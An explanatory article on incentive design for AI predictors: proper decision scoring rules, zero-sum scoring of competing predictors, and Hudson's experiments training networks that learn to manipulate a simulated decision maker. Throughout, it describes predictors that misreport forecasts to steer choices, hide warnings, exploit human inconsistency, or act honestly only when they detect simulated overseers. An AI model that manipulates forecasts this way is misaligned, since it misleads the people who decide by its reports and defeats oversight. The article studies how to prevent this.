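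Chen and colleagues assume that the expert cares only about its average reward, an assumption they consider reasonable when the reward is small. Suppose one project is certain to earn $1 million and another has an even chance of earning $2.5 million or nothing. A company that wants the highest average profit prefers the second project. An expert with a 1% share might prefer a certain $10,000 to an even chance of $25,000 or nothing, and so recommend the first project.

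### What a lone expert will reveal

A decision maker may also want to know what to expect from the recommended option. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out how much of this information an expert can be paid to reveal when the decision maker wants to maximize expected utility. They call a rule for paying the expert a decision scoring rule. Such a rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than an honest recommendation and forecast.

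In the simplest case, the expert recommends an option and reports its expected utility, *m*. The decision maker takes the option and gets an outcome with utility *y*. Apart from some extreme cases, a decision scoring rule is proper exactly when it has the form

*s*(*m*, *y*) = *F*(*m*) + *f*(*m*)(*y* − *m*),

where *F* is a convex function and *f*(*m*) is its slope at *m*, which must never be negative. (If *F* has a corner at *m*, the slope of any line that touches it there from below will do.) If the slope is above zero, the expert has a strict incentive to recommend the best option. Othman and Sandholm's rule is the case in which *F*(*m*) = *m*², success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0.

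Oesterheld and Conitzer's main theorem also covers a decision maker who will see some private evidence before choosing. For example, a company might be waiting for a confidential test result. The expert recommends an option for each possible result and estimates how likely each result is. Let *t* be a list of the true probabilities of the results, followed by each probability multiplied by the expected utility of the option recommended for that result. Let *r* be the expert's report of the same list. The rule is proper exactly when its expected score can be written as

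*f*(*r*) · (*t* − *r*) + *F*(*r*),

where *F* is convex and *f* is a subgradient of *F*, which is the equivalent of a slope for a function of several numbers. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The entries of *f* that multiply utilities must never be negative.

#### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret these formulas as a sale of shares. Each share pays the expert the decision maker's utility, and the price rises as the expert buys more. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the price per share for the next small fraction of a share is half the number of shares the expert already holds.

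If the expert recommends A, each share pays 0.50 on average, so the expert buys until the price reaches 0.50. It pays 0.25 in total for one share and expects a profit of 0.25. If it recommends B, it buys half a share, which costs 0.0625 and pays 0.125 on average, so it expects a profit of 0.0625.

The shares give the expert a reason to recommend the best option, and we can infer from the number it buys how much it thinks the shares are worth. The slope can't be negative because the expert would then hold a negative number of shares, like a short seller, and profit when the project went badly.

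#### Why only the average comes out

A proper decision scoring rule can't give the expert a strict reason to reveal anything about the recommended option's outcome except its expected utility. Suppose a company cares about average profit and has three investments that each earn $50 on average:

- X always earns $50.
- Y earns nothing or $100, with equal probability.
- Z earns $50 half the time, nothing a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time.

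An honest expert must expect the same score from all three. If it expected a higher score from X than from Y, for example, it would recommend X even when X was slightly worse.

Z is an equal mixture of X and Y. If the expert forecasts Z's distribution, its expected score when Z is the true distribution is therefore the average of its expected scores if X were true and if Y were true. Neither of those can be higher than the honest score. Neither can be lower, because their average is the honest score for Z. The forecast must get the honest score in every case, so the expert can recommend X and falsely give it a 25% chance of earning nothing without lowering its expected score.

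When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected utility determines the full distribution, so this limit doesn't matter. It does matter for a company that wants to set aside cash for a bad year, or a hospital that wants to prepare for a particular complication. Competing predictors with the same knowledge have a strict incentive to forecast the full distribution for the option taken.

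Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the limit also applies to several experts, provided each expert could hold any belief, no matter what the others report. Hudson's predictors do not meet this condition, because each already knows everything the others know.

#### Paying for good luck

Rewarding results can also mean giving an expert a reward for advice that the decision maker didn't need. In the running example, the expert expects a reward of 0.25 for recommending A even if the decision maker already knew that A was better and how likely it was to succeed. If A's chance of success were 80%, the expert would expect 0.64 for the same advice.

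In a prediction market, a trader who has no information beyond what the current price reflects can expect to earn nothing. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a proper rule for decisions can't reward experts in proportion to how much their reports change the decision maker's beliefs. They suggest deciding in advance how many shares to offer each expert, based on how much the decision maker would pay to learn what the expert knows.

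### Giving the two jobs to different predictors

A decision maker with two predictors doesn't have to make them compete. In an online discussion of the 2023 post, Oesterheld suggested giving one the job of recommending an option and the other the job of forecasting its outcome:

1. The first predictor recommends an option.
2. The second forecasts the outcome of that option.
3. The decision maker takes the option and observes the outcome.
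4. The decision maker pays the first predictor in proportion to the utility of the outcome, and the second according to a strictly proper scoring rule.

In the running example, the first predictor expects 0.50 from A and 0.25 from B, so it recommends A. The second would prefer B, which is easier to predict, but it can no longer affect the choice, so it does best to report a 50% chance of success for A. The decision maker gets the best option the first predictor knows of and an honest forecast of the full distribution.

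Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar scheme for a special case. The first expert has a 50% chance of learning which option is best, while the second always knows the outcome distribution for every option. If the first expert makes a recommendation, the decision maker follows it and pays the second only for accuracy. Otherwise, the second expert makes the recommendation, and the decision maker pays that expert according to a proper decision scoring rule.

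#### When the two know different things

The division of labour keeps both predictors honest even when they have different information. In the earlier example, A succeeds with probability 60% and B with probability 20%, but one predictor believes the chances are 50% and 52%. When the two compete under the optimistic rule, the informed predictor understates A and the decision maker takes B. If the informed predictor's job is instead to recommend an option, it recommends A.

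If the mistaken predictor makes the recommendation, it recommends B. The informed predictor then honestly forecasts a 20% chance of success, but the decision maker has to take B anyway. Suppose the decision maker instead announces that it will switch to A if the forecast for B is below 30%. This lets it act on a warning about B, but also gives the informed predictor a reason to hide that warning by falsely reporting 30%. The informed predictor can expect a log score of −0.526 if it does this, compared with −0.673 at best if the decision maker switches.

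The order of the reports matters for the same reason. If the second predictor forecasts every option and the first predictor reads those forecasts before recommending one, the second may try to mislead the first. It is safer for the first predictor to estimate the expected utility of its recommendation, and for the second to read that estimate before giving its forecast. This combines some of their knowledge, but too late to improve the choice.

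### Who judges what is good

Oesterheld asked what advantage zero-sum scoring has over this simpler scheme. Hudson's side answered that the two-job scheme requires the decision maker to specify a utility function to reward the first predictor. Someone who could write down everything they value as a utility function would not need predictors, because they could train an AI system to maximize that function directly.

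Oesterheld replied that nobody has to write the function down. The decision maker can ask a single predictor for a full distribution for each option, then choose the option it likes best. Once it sees the outcome, it only has to judge how good that outcome was and reward the predictor accordingly. With zero-sum scoring, the decision maker never has to rate an outcome, but it does have to compare whole distributions.

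For example, a patient who has recovered from an operation can say how well it went, but beforehand would have to weigh every possible complication against every possible degree of recovery. Oesterheld thought that people would judge single outcomes much better than distributions, partly because they are often inconsistent about risk. A predictor with an incentive to find options whose distributions look good might exploit those inconsistencies.

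Hudson's side thought it safer for a person to choose after looking at the forecast distributions. A system that maximizes a written function may find an option that scores well because the function left something out, whereas a person comparing forecasts isn't searching for options that exploit such omissions. Oesterheld answered that a person can choose this way under either scheme, so this is no reason to prefer zero-sum scoring.

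If both competing predictors are honest, neither gains by making an option look attractive. The concern about exploiting people's inconsistencies therefore applies more to a predictor whose reward rises with the decision maker's satisfaction, or to a separate system rewarded when someone adopts its proposals.

#### Tampering with the judgement

In the published paper, Hudson adds that rewarding good results can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or its ability to report those values. This objection applies even if the decision maker judges only the outcome that occurs.

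Suppose option T never really succeeds but always leads the decision maker to report success. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, a predictor that foresees this expects a score of 1 from T and only 0.25 from A, so it has a strong reason to recommend T.

Under zero-sum scoring, two competing predictors that both foresee the false report expect a score of zero from either option, so neither has a reason to promote T. But if the decision maker asks only how likely a report of success is under each option, both will honestly say 100% for T, and the decision maker may choose T without their promoting it. To avoid this, the decision maker has to ask about the real outcome and have a way of checking it that T doesn't corrupt, which zero-sum scoring does not provide.

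#### Preferences that are not about averages

The two sides agreed that zero-sum scoring works for any consistent ranking of distributions, while rewarding a predictor in proportion to utility works only for a decision maker who wants to maximize expected utility. Oesterheld himself described this advantage of zero-sum scoring after talking to the 2023 post's other author.

If two competing predictors know the true distributions, the optimistic rule leads the investor with a 5% limit on the risk of ruin to choose the middle investment in every equilibrium. The investor ranks the investments, so neither predictor needs a reason to prefer that one.

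Oesterheld did not consider this advantage very important, since he finds expected utility a much more plausible goal than the alternatives. The advantage also has a limit. An investor who always picks the second-riskiest investment has no fixed ranking of distributions, because the choice depends on what else is on the list. A predictor could change the decision, without gaining or losing anything, by misreporting the riskiest investment, which the investor won't take and so won't test.

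### Why a symmetric score has to be zero-sum

A decision maker who is willing to reward good outcomes therefore does not need competition. Hudson argues that zero-sum scoring is the only choice for a decision maker who wants a symmetric score.

Adding a second predictor doesn't by itself remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose A succeeds with probability 40% and B with probability 35%, the decision maker follows the optimistic rule, and each predictor receives an ordinary log score. If one predictor is honest, the other has an expected score of −0.673 for honesty and −0.653 for exaggerating B's probability to just above 40%. Subtracting the rival's score removes this gain, since the expected score is then −0.005 for exaggerating and zero for honesty.

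Hudson's 2024 preprint states the uniqueness theorem broadly. If a symmetric scoring rule and decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be zero-sum. In that version, quasi-strictly proper means that two conditions hold. Honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the truly best option and every predictor forecasts it honestly.

This wording is too broad because it doesn't require the scoring rule to work for different kinds of decision maker. Suppose a decision maker wants the most predictable outcome, whatever it is. Two predictors with ordinary log scores also do best when the outcome is most predictable, so they have no reason to mislead the decision maker. Their scoring rules are symmetric and meet the preprint's definition, but the scores don't sum to zero.

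The 2025 version of Hudson's theorem requires the scoring rule to work for any complete and transitive preferences, which excludes this example. It also uses a stricter definition, under which a predictor must have a strict incentive to forecast the chosen option honestly and must never gain by misreporting the others, whichever option the decision maker chooses and whatever the rivals report. The preprint's definition applies only to equilibria, so it is a weak basis for a theorem about how the rule scores every possible set of reports.

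The formula also differs slightly. The preprint lets the designer add a constant to each zero-sum score, while the conference version lets the designer add any amount that depends only on the rivals' reports. A predictor can't change that amount by changing its own report. Unlike the subsidy in a decision market, the amount can't depend on which option the decision maker takes.

Even the stricter theorem seems to need one more assumption, that a rival's report can't change the multiplier on a predictor's score. Suppose the designer doubles one of two predictors' zero-sum scores whenever its rival gave some outcome of the chosen option a probability above 90%. The two scores may no longer sum to zero, and they don't fit Hudson's formula. But the proof of the main theorem still works, because a predictor can't affect its own multiplier for a given option and still gains only when its forecast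 for that option is more accurate than its rival's. Since the predictors still have to outperform each other, this exception isn't a real alternative to competition.

The schemes that reward good results fall outside the theorem because they are not symmetric. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, a 50% forecast earns 0.75 if the option succeeds and −0.25 if it fails, whereas a symmetric rule would give it the same score either way. Shares pay more for outcomes with higher utility. The scheme with two jobs also rewards the recommending predictor more for such outcomes, and it treats the two predictors differently. Weighted exploration can use a symmetric score, but it falls outside the theorem because the decision maker sometimes has to take a worse option.

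Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers will have to build in zero-sum scoring deliberately. That conclusion follows for developers who train predictors on a symmetric objective, such as the usual logarithmic loss, and always choose the option with the best-looking forecast. Developers who can reliably judge results have other options.

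## Training experiments with a simulated decision maker

The theorems about zero-sum scoring apply to predictors that work out which report has the highest expected score. Training a neural network instead involves many small changes to its weights, each in a direction that improves the score. Hudson ran two experiments to see whether zero-sum scoring also works in this setting. The first tested whether it stops a network from learning to manipulate a decision maker, and the second tested whether it can remove manipulation that a network has already learned.

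Both experiments take place in a small simulated world with eight options and eight possible outcomes. Eight more variables describe the situation, much as age and symptoms might describe a patient. A neural network with random weights takes a situation and an option and returns the true probability of each outcome.

The decision maker is a simple program with a randomly generated utility function. It uses the forecasts to calculate each option's expected utility, then chooses at random by softmax, so options with higher expected utility are more likely to be chosen. If it has two forecasts for an option, it uses the more favourable one. The predictor is another neural network, which forecasts the outcomes of all eight options and receives a logarithmic score.

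### Training through the decision maker's choice

A forecast affects the predictor's expected score through its accuracy and through its influence on the choice. As before, let *dₐ* be the probability that the decision maker takes option *a*, and *Eₐ* the expected ordinary score of the forecast for that option. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. By the product rule,

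∇ Σ *dₐEₐ* = Σ *dₐ*∇*Eₐ* + Σ *Eₐ*∇*dₐ*.

Hudson trained the network on both sums on the right. The first makes the forecasts more accurate, and the second makes the decision maker more likely to take options with high scores, which are the predictable ones.

Ordinary training uses only the first sum. After the decision maker takes an option, the developer adjusts the network to give the observed outcome a higher probability. The calculation treats the choice and the outcome as fixed data, so it ignores how a different forecast would have changed them. Treutlein and Hudson analysed this kind of training for single forecasts in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They describe it in terms of a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating the gradient.

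In the intensive care example, no single forecast can be correct, so ordinary training would never settle on one. Hudson notes that the forecast would keep fluctuating across the 70% threshold.

Training on both sums is artificial because it requires a formula for how the choice responds to every forecast. A programmer has that formula for a simulated decision maker but not for a hospital. Hudson used this training because it is the simplest way to make a small network manipulative, and because it shows whether zero-sum scoring works even when training directly rewards manipulation.

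The softmax rule is useful for the same reason. Under the max rule, a small change in a forecast usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the second sum would almost always be zero and the network would not learn to influence the choice. But the main theorem assumes a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best, and the simulated one doesn't, so the experiments are closer to Hudson's results on random choice. The problem is still not trivial, because softmax alone does not keep a single predictor honest.

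Treutlein and Hudson describe more realistic ways training could reward steering. Policy gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, sample different outputs and reinforce those that earn high scores. They would reinforce a false forecast that led to a predictable outcome, even if nobody had a formula for the decision maker's behaviour. Developers could also reward steering by testing many training settings and keeping whichever produced the best total score.

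### Preventing manipulation

The first experiment compared three ways of training the network:

- **No intervention:** The network receives its ordinary score.
- **Identical copy:** The network receives its score minus that of a frozen copy that makes the same forecasts.
- **Dropout:** The network makes two forecasts, with a different random part of it switched off each time, so the forecasts differ slightly. Training improves each forecast against the other, which it treats as fixed.

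Hudson used dropout in all three versions so that it would not account for any difference between them. In a project update on Manifund, a website for funding research and charitable projects, Hudson explains that using dropout avoids having to train a second model.

Hudson presents the results as graphs, without giving the values in the text. Without an intervention, the network became the most accurate of the three on the options the decision maker chose. Its accuracy across all eight options, counted equally, rose at first and then fell sharply. When the two accuracy measures diverged, the decision maker's utility stopped improving.

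With either version of zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy improved and utility continued to rise. The two versions performed about equally well, and each differed significantly from no intervention in accuracy and utility.

The manipulative network leads to the worst decisions, but it looks like the best of the three when judged by accuracy on the options taken, the only measure available outside a simulation.

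Hudson explains that manipulation compounds during training. If the forecast for an option is very inaccurate, the network can raise its score by making the decision maker avoid that option. This weakens its incentive to correct the forecast, especially if a correction would make the decision maker more likely to choose that option.

The running example, where A's true chance of success is 50% and B's is 25%, shows how this can happen. The decision maker again gives each option a softmax weight of e^(10*p*), and the forecast for B stays at 25%. If the forecast for A starts above about 26%, small changes that raise the expected score move it to about 47%, close to the truth. If it starts at 20%, they move it down to about 6%. A network that is badly wrong about a good option early in training can therefore end up even further from the truth.

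### Why an identical copy works

Let *Cₐ* be the frozen copy's expected score for option *a*. Training treats *Cₐ* as constant, so the gradient of the zero-sum score is

∇ Σ *dₐ*(*Eₐ* − *Cₐ*) = Σ *dₐ*∇*Eₐ* + Σ (*Eₐ* − *Cₐ*)∇*dₐ*

= Σ *dₐ*∇*Eₐ*, because *Eₐ* = *Cₐ* for every option.

Scoring the network against a frozen copy of itself removes the reward for steering the decision while keeping the reward for accuracy. The network's score is always zero before each adjustment, but the network can still learn because a more accurate forecast would score higher than the frozen copy's.

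The result is the same as keeping the ordinary score and cutting the gradient that passes through the choice. Standard machine learning software has a command for cutting the gradient, so a developer who trains a network this way does not need a copy.

Zero-sum scoring could be more useful when the training method uses scores directly and there is no such gradient to cut. The developer would then have to score candidate networks against each other. If the developer instead scored each of 100 candidates against an identical copy of itself, all 100 would score zero, and the developer could not tell from the scores which was most accurate.

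### Removing manipulation

The second experiment started with a network that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Hudson trained it further in three ways: against an identical copy, with two dropout forecasts, and with the ordinary score but no gradient through the decision maker's choice. Hudson compares the last method to training on historical data, which a network cannot influence.

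The identical copy and the cut gradient gave similar results, as the formula predicts. The dropout version removed manipulation faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision maker higher utility. Its advantage in accuracy and utility was statistically significant over the cut gradient but not over the identical copy.

This combination is puzzling because the identical copy and the cut gradient should train the network in the same way, and it leaves some doubt about how large the benefit of dropout is. Hudson writes in the abstract that zero-sum training can eliminate manipulation that a network has already learned, and adds in the paper that it does so better than simply removing the incentive to manipulate. Only the dropout version supports the second claim.

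#### What dropout might add

Hudson has offered two explanations for the apparent benefit and describes both as speculative. The December 2024 preprint suggests that dropout leads the decision maker to take a wider range of options during training. The conference version suggests that small differences between the forecasts help a stuck network, because the more accurate forecast benefits if the decision maker takes the option being forecast.

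The running example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose one forecast puts A at 10%, a rival forecast puts it at 6%, and both correctly put B at 25%. The table gives the slope of the first forecast's expected score with respect to its probability for A. A positive slope means training raises that probability towards the true 50%.

| Training method | Effect through accuracy | Effect through the choice | Total slope |
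|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.81 | −0.96 | −0.15 |
| Identical copy or cut gradient | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Rival forecast of 6% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 1.16 |

Without an intervention, the forecast gets worse, because a more accurate forecast would make A more likely to be chosen, which would lower the score by more than the extra accuracy would raise it. With an identical copy as the rival, only accuracy affects the score. With the slightly worse rival, the first forecaster also scores higher when the decision maker chooses A, so training corrects its forecast more strongly. The rival's 6% forecast does not push the choice the other way, because the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast.

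The preprint's explanation could also be correct. The decision maker would take A about 13% of the time with only the 6% forecast, but takes it about 18% with both forecasts because it uses the 10% figure. This gives A more weight in training. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping both dropout forecasts but cutting the gradient through the choice. Any remaining benefit could not come from the incentive to get A chosen.

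### Variations on the experiments

Hudson repeated the experiments with several changes and found no major differences in the results:

- The decision maker averaged the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one.
- It chose only among options with above-median expected utility.
- The Brier score replaced the logarithmic score.
- More than two forecasts competed.
- The network first trained on historical data.

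The second change is the best test of whether the decision maker has to be willing to take every option. Zero-sum scoring still worked even though half of the options had no chance of selection. This fits Hudson's result on randomizing among acceptable options, since a cutoff at the median meets all three of its conditions, while a cutoff at the average does not.

The last change makes the experiment somewhat more realistic, since developers usually train large models on existing data before using them for new tasks. The experiment does not show what a large model would do when it first encountered a decision it could influence.

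#### Predictors with different information

Hudson treats the dropout experiment as evidence about predictors that have different information and therefore disagree. According to the update on Manifund, private information made no difference in the toy model. This is encouraging because the main theorem assumes that the predictors have the same beliefs.

But two dropout forecasts are a weak test of that assumption. They come from the same network and use the same description of the situation, so they differ only because different parts of the network are switched off. In the earlier example, the informed predictor that misled the decision maker knew that its rival greatly overestimated B. A dropout forecast has no such lasting advantage, because the next random draw may make its rival more accurate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether zero-sum scoring would work for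 two separately trained systems, each with its own data.

### From the simulation to real decisions

The simulated decision maker always knows its utility function and can calculate expected utility exactly. People often can't do either, and the experiments do not test whether zero-sum scoring leads to good decisions in that case.

The experiments also do not test predictors that plan. In the simulation, the training algorithm calculates how a forecast will affect the choice, and the network only has to learn the resulting pattern. A more capable predictor might work out for itself how its forecasts affect the choice. It could behave honestly with simulated decision makers and still manipulate people if it could tell the two apart.

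This possibility matters for a training method that Hudson suggested in an online discussion of the results. Human decisions would probably be too expensive to include throughout the training of a large model, so developers could mix in forecasts for simple AI decision makers. Earlier models could generate many of the examples. Hudson acknowledged that a model might learn to avoid manipulation only in these examples, but thought that would be a somewhat unnatural thing to learn from them.

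In the conference paper, Hudson calls for experiments in more complex environments, especially with real-world data. Elsewhere, Hudson was less optimistic about larger versions of the same experiment, because the theory is mainly about systems that pursue goals more actively than the models available at the time.

Hudson proposed an experiment that would avoid the artificial gradient. Developers would train a population of predictors and repeatedly keep those with the best scores. This selection could favour manipulation without a formula for how the decision maker responds. The developers would then use the predictors' forecasts to collect human feedback and train another AI system on that feedback. Hudson expects this system to learn to make outcomes predictable instead of giving people what they want.

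As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Hudson's experiments and no test of the method with language models.
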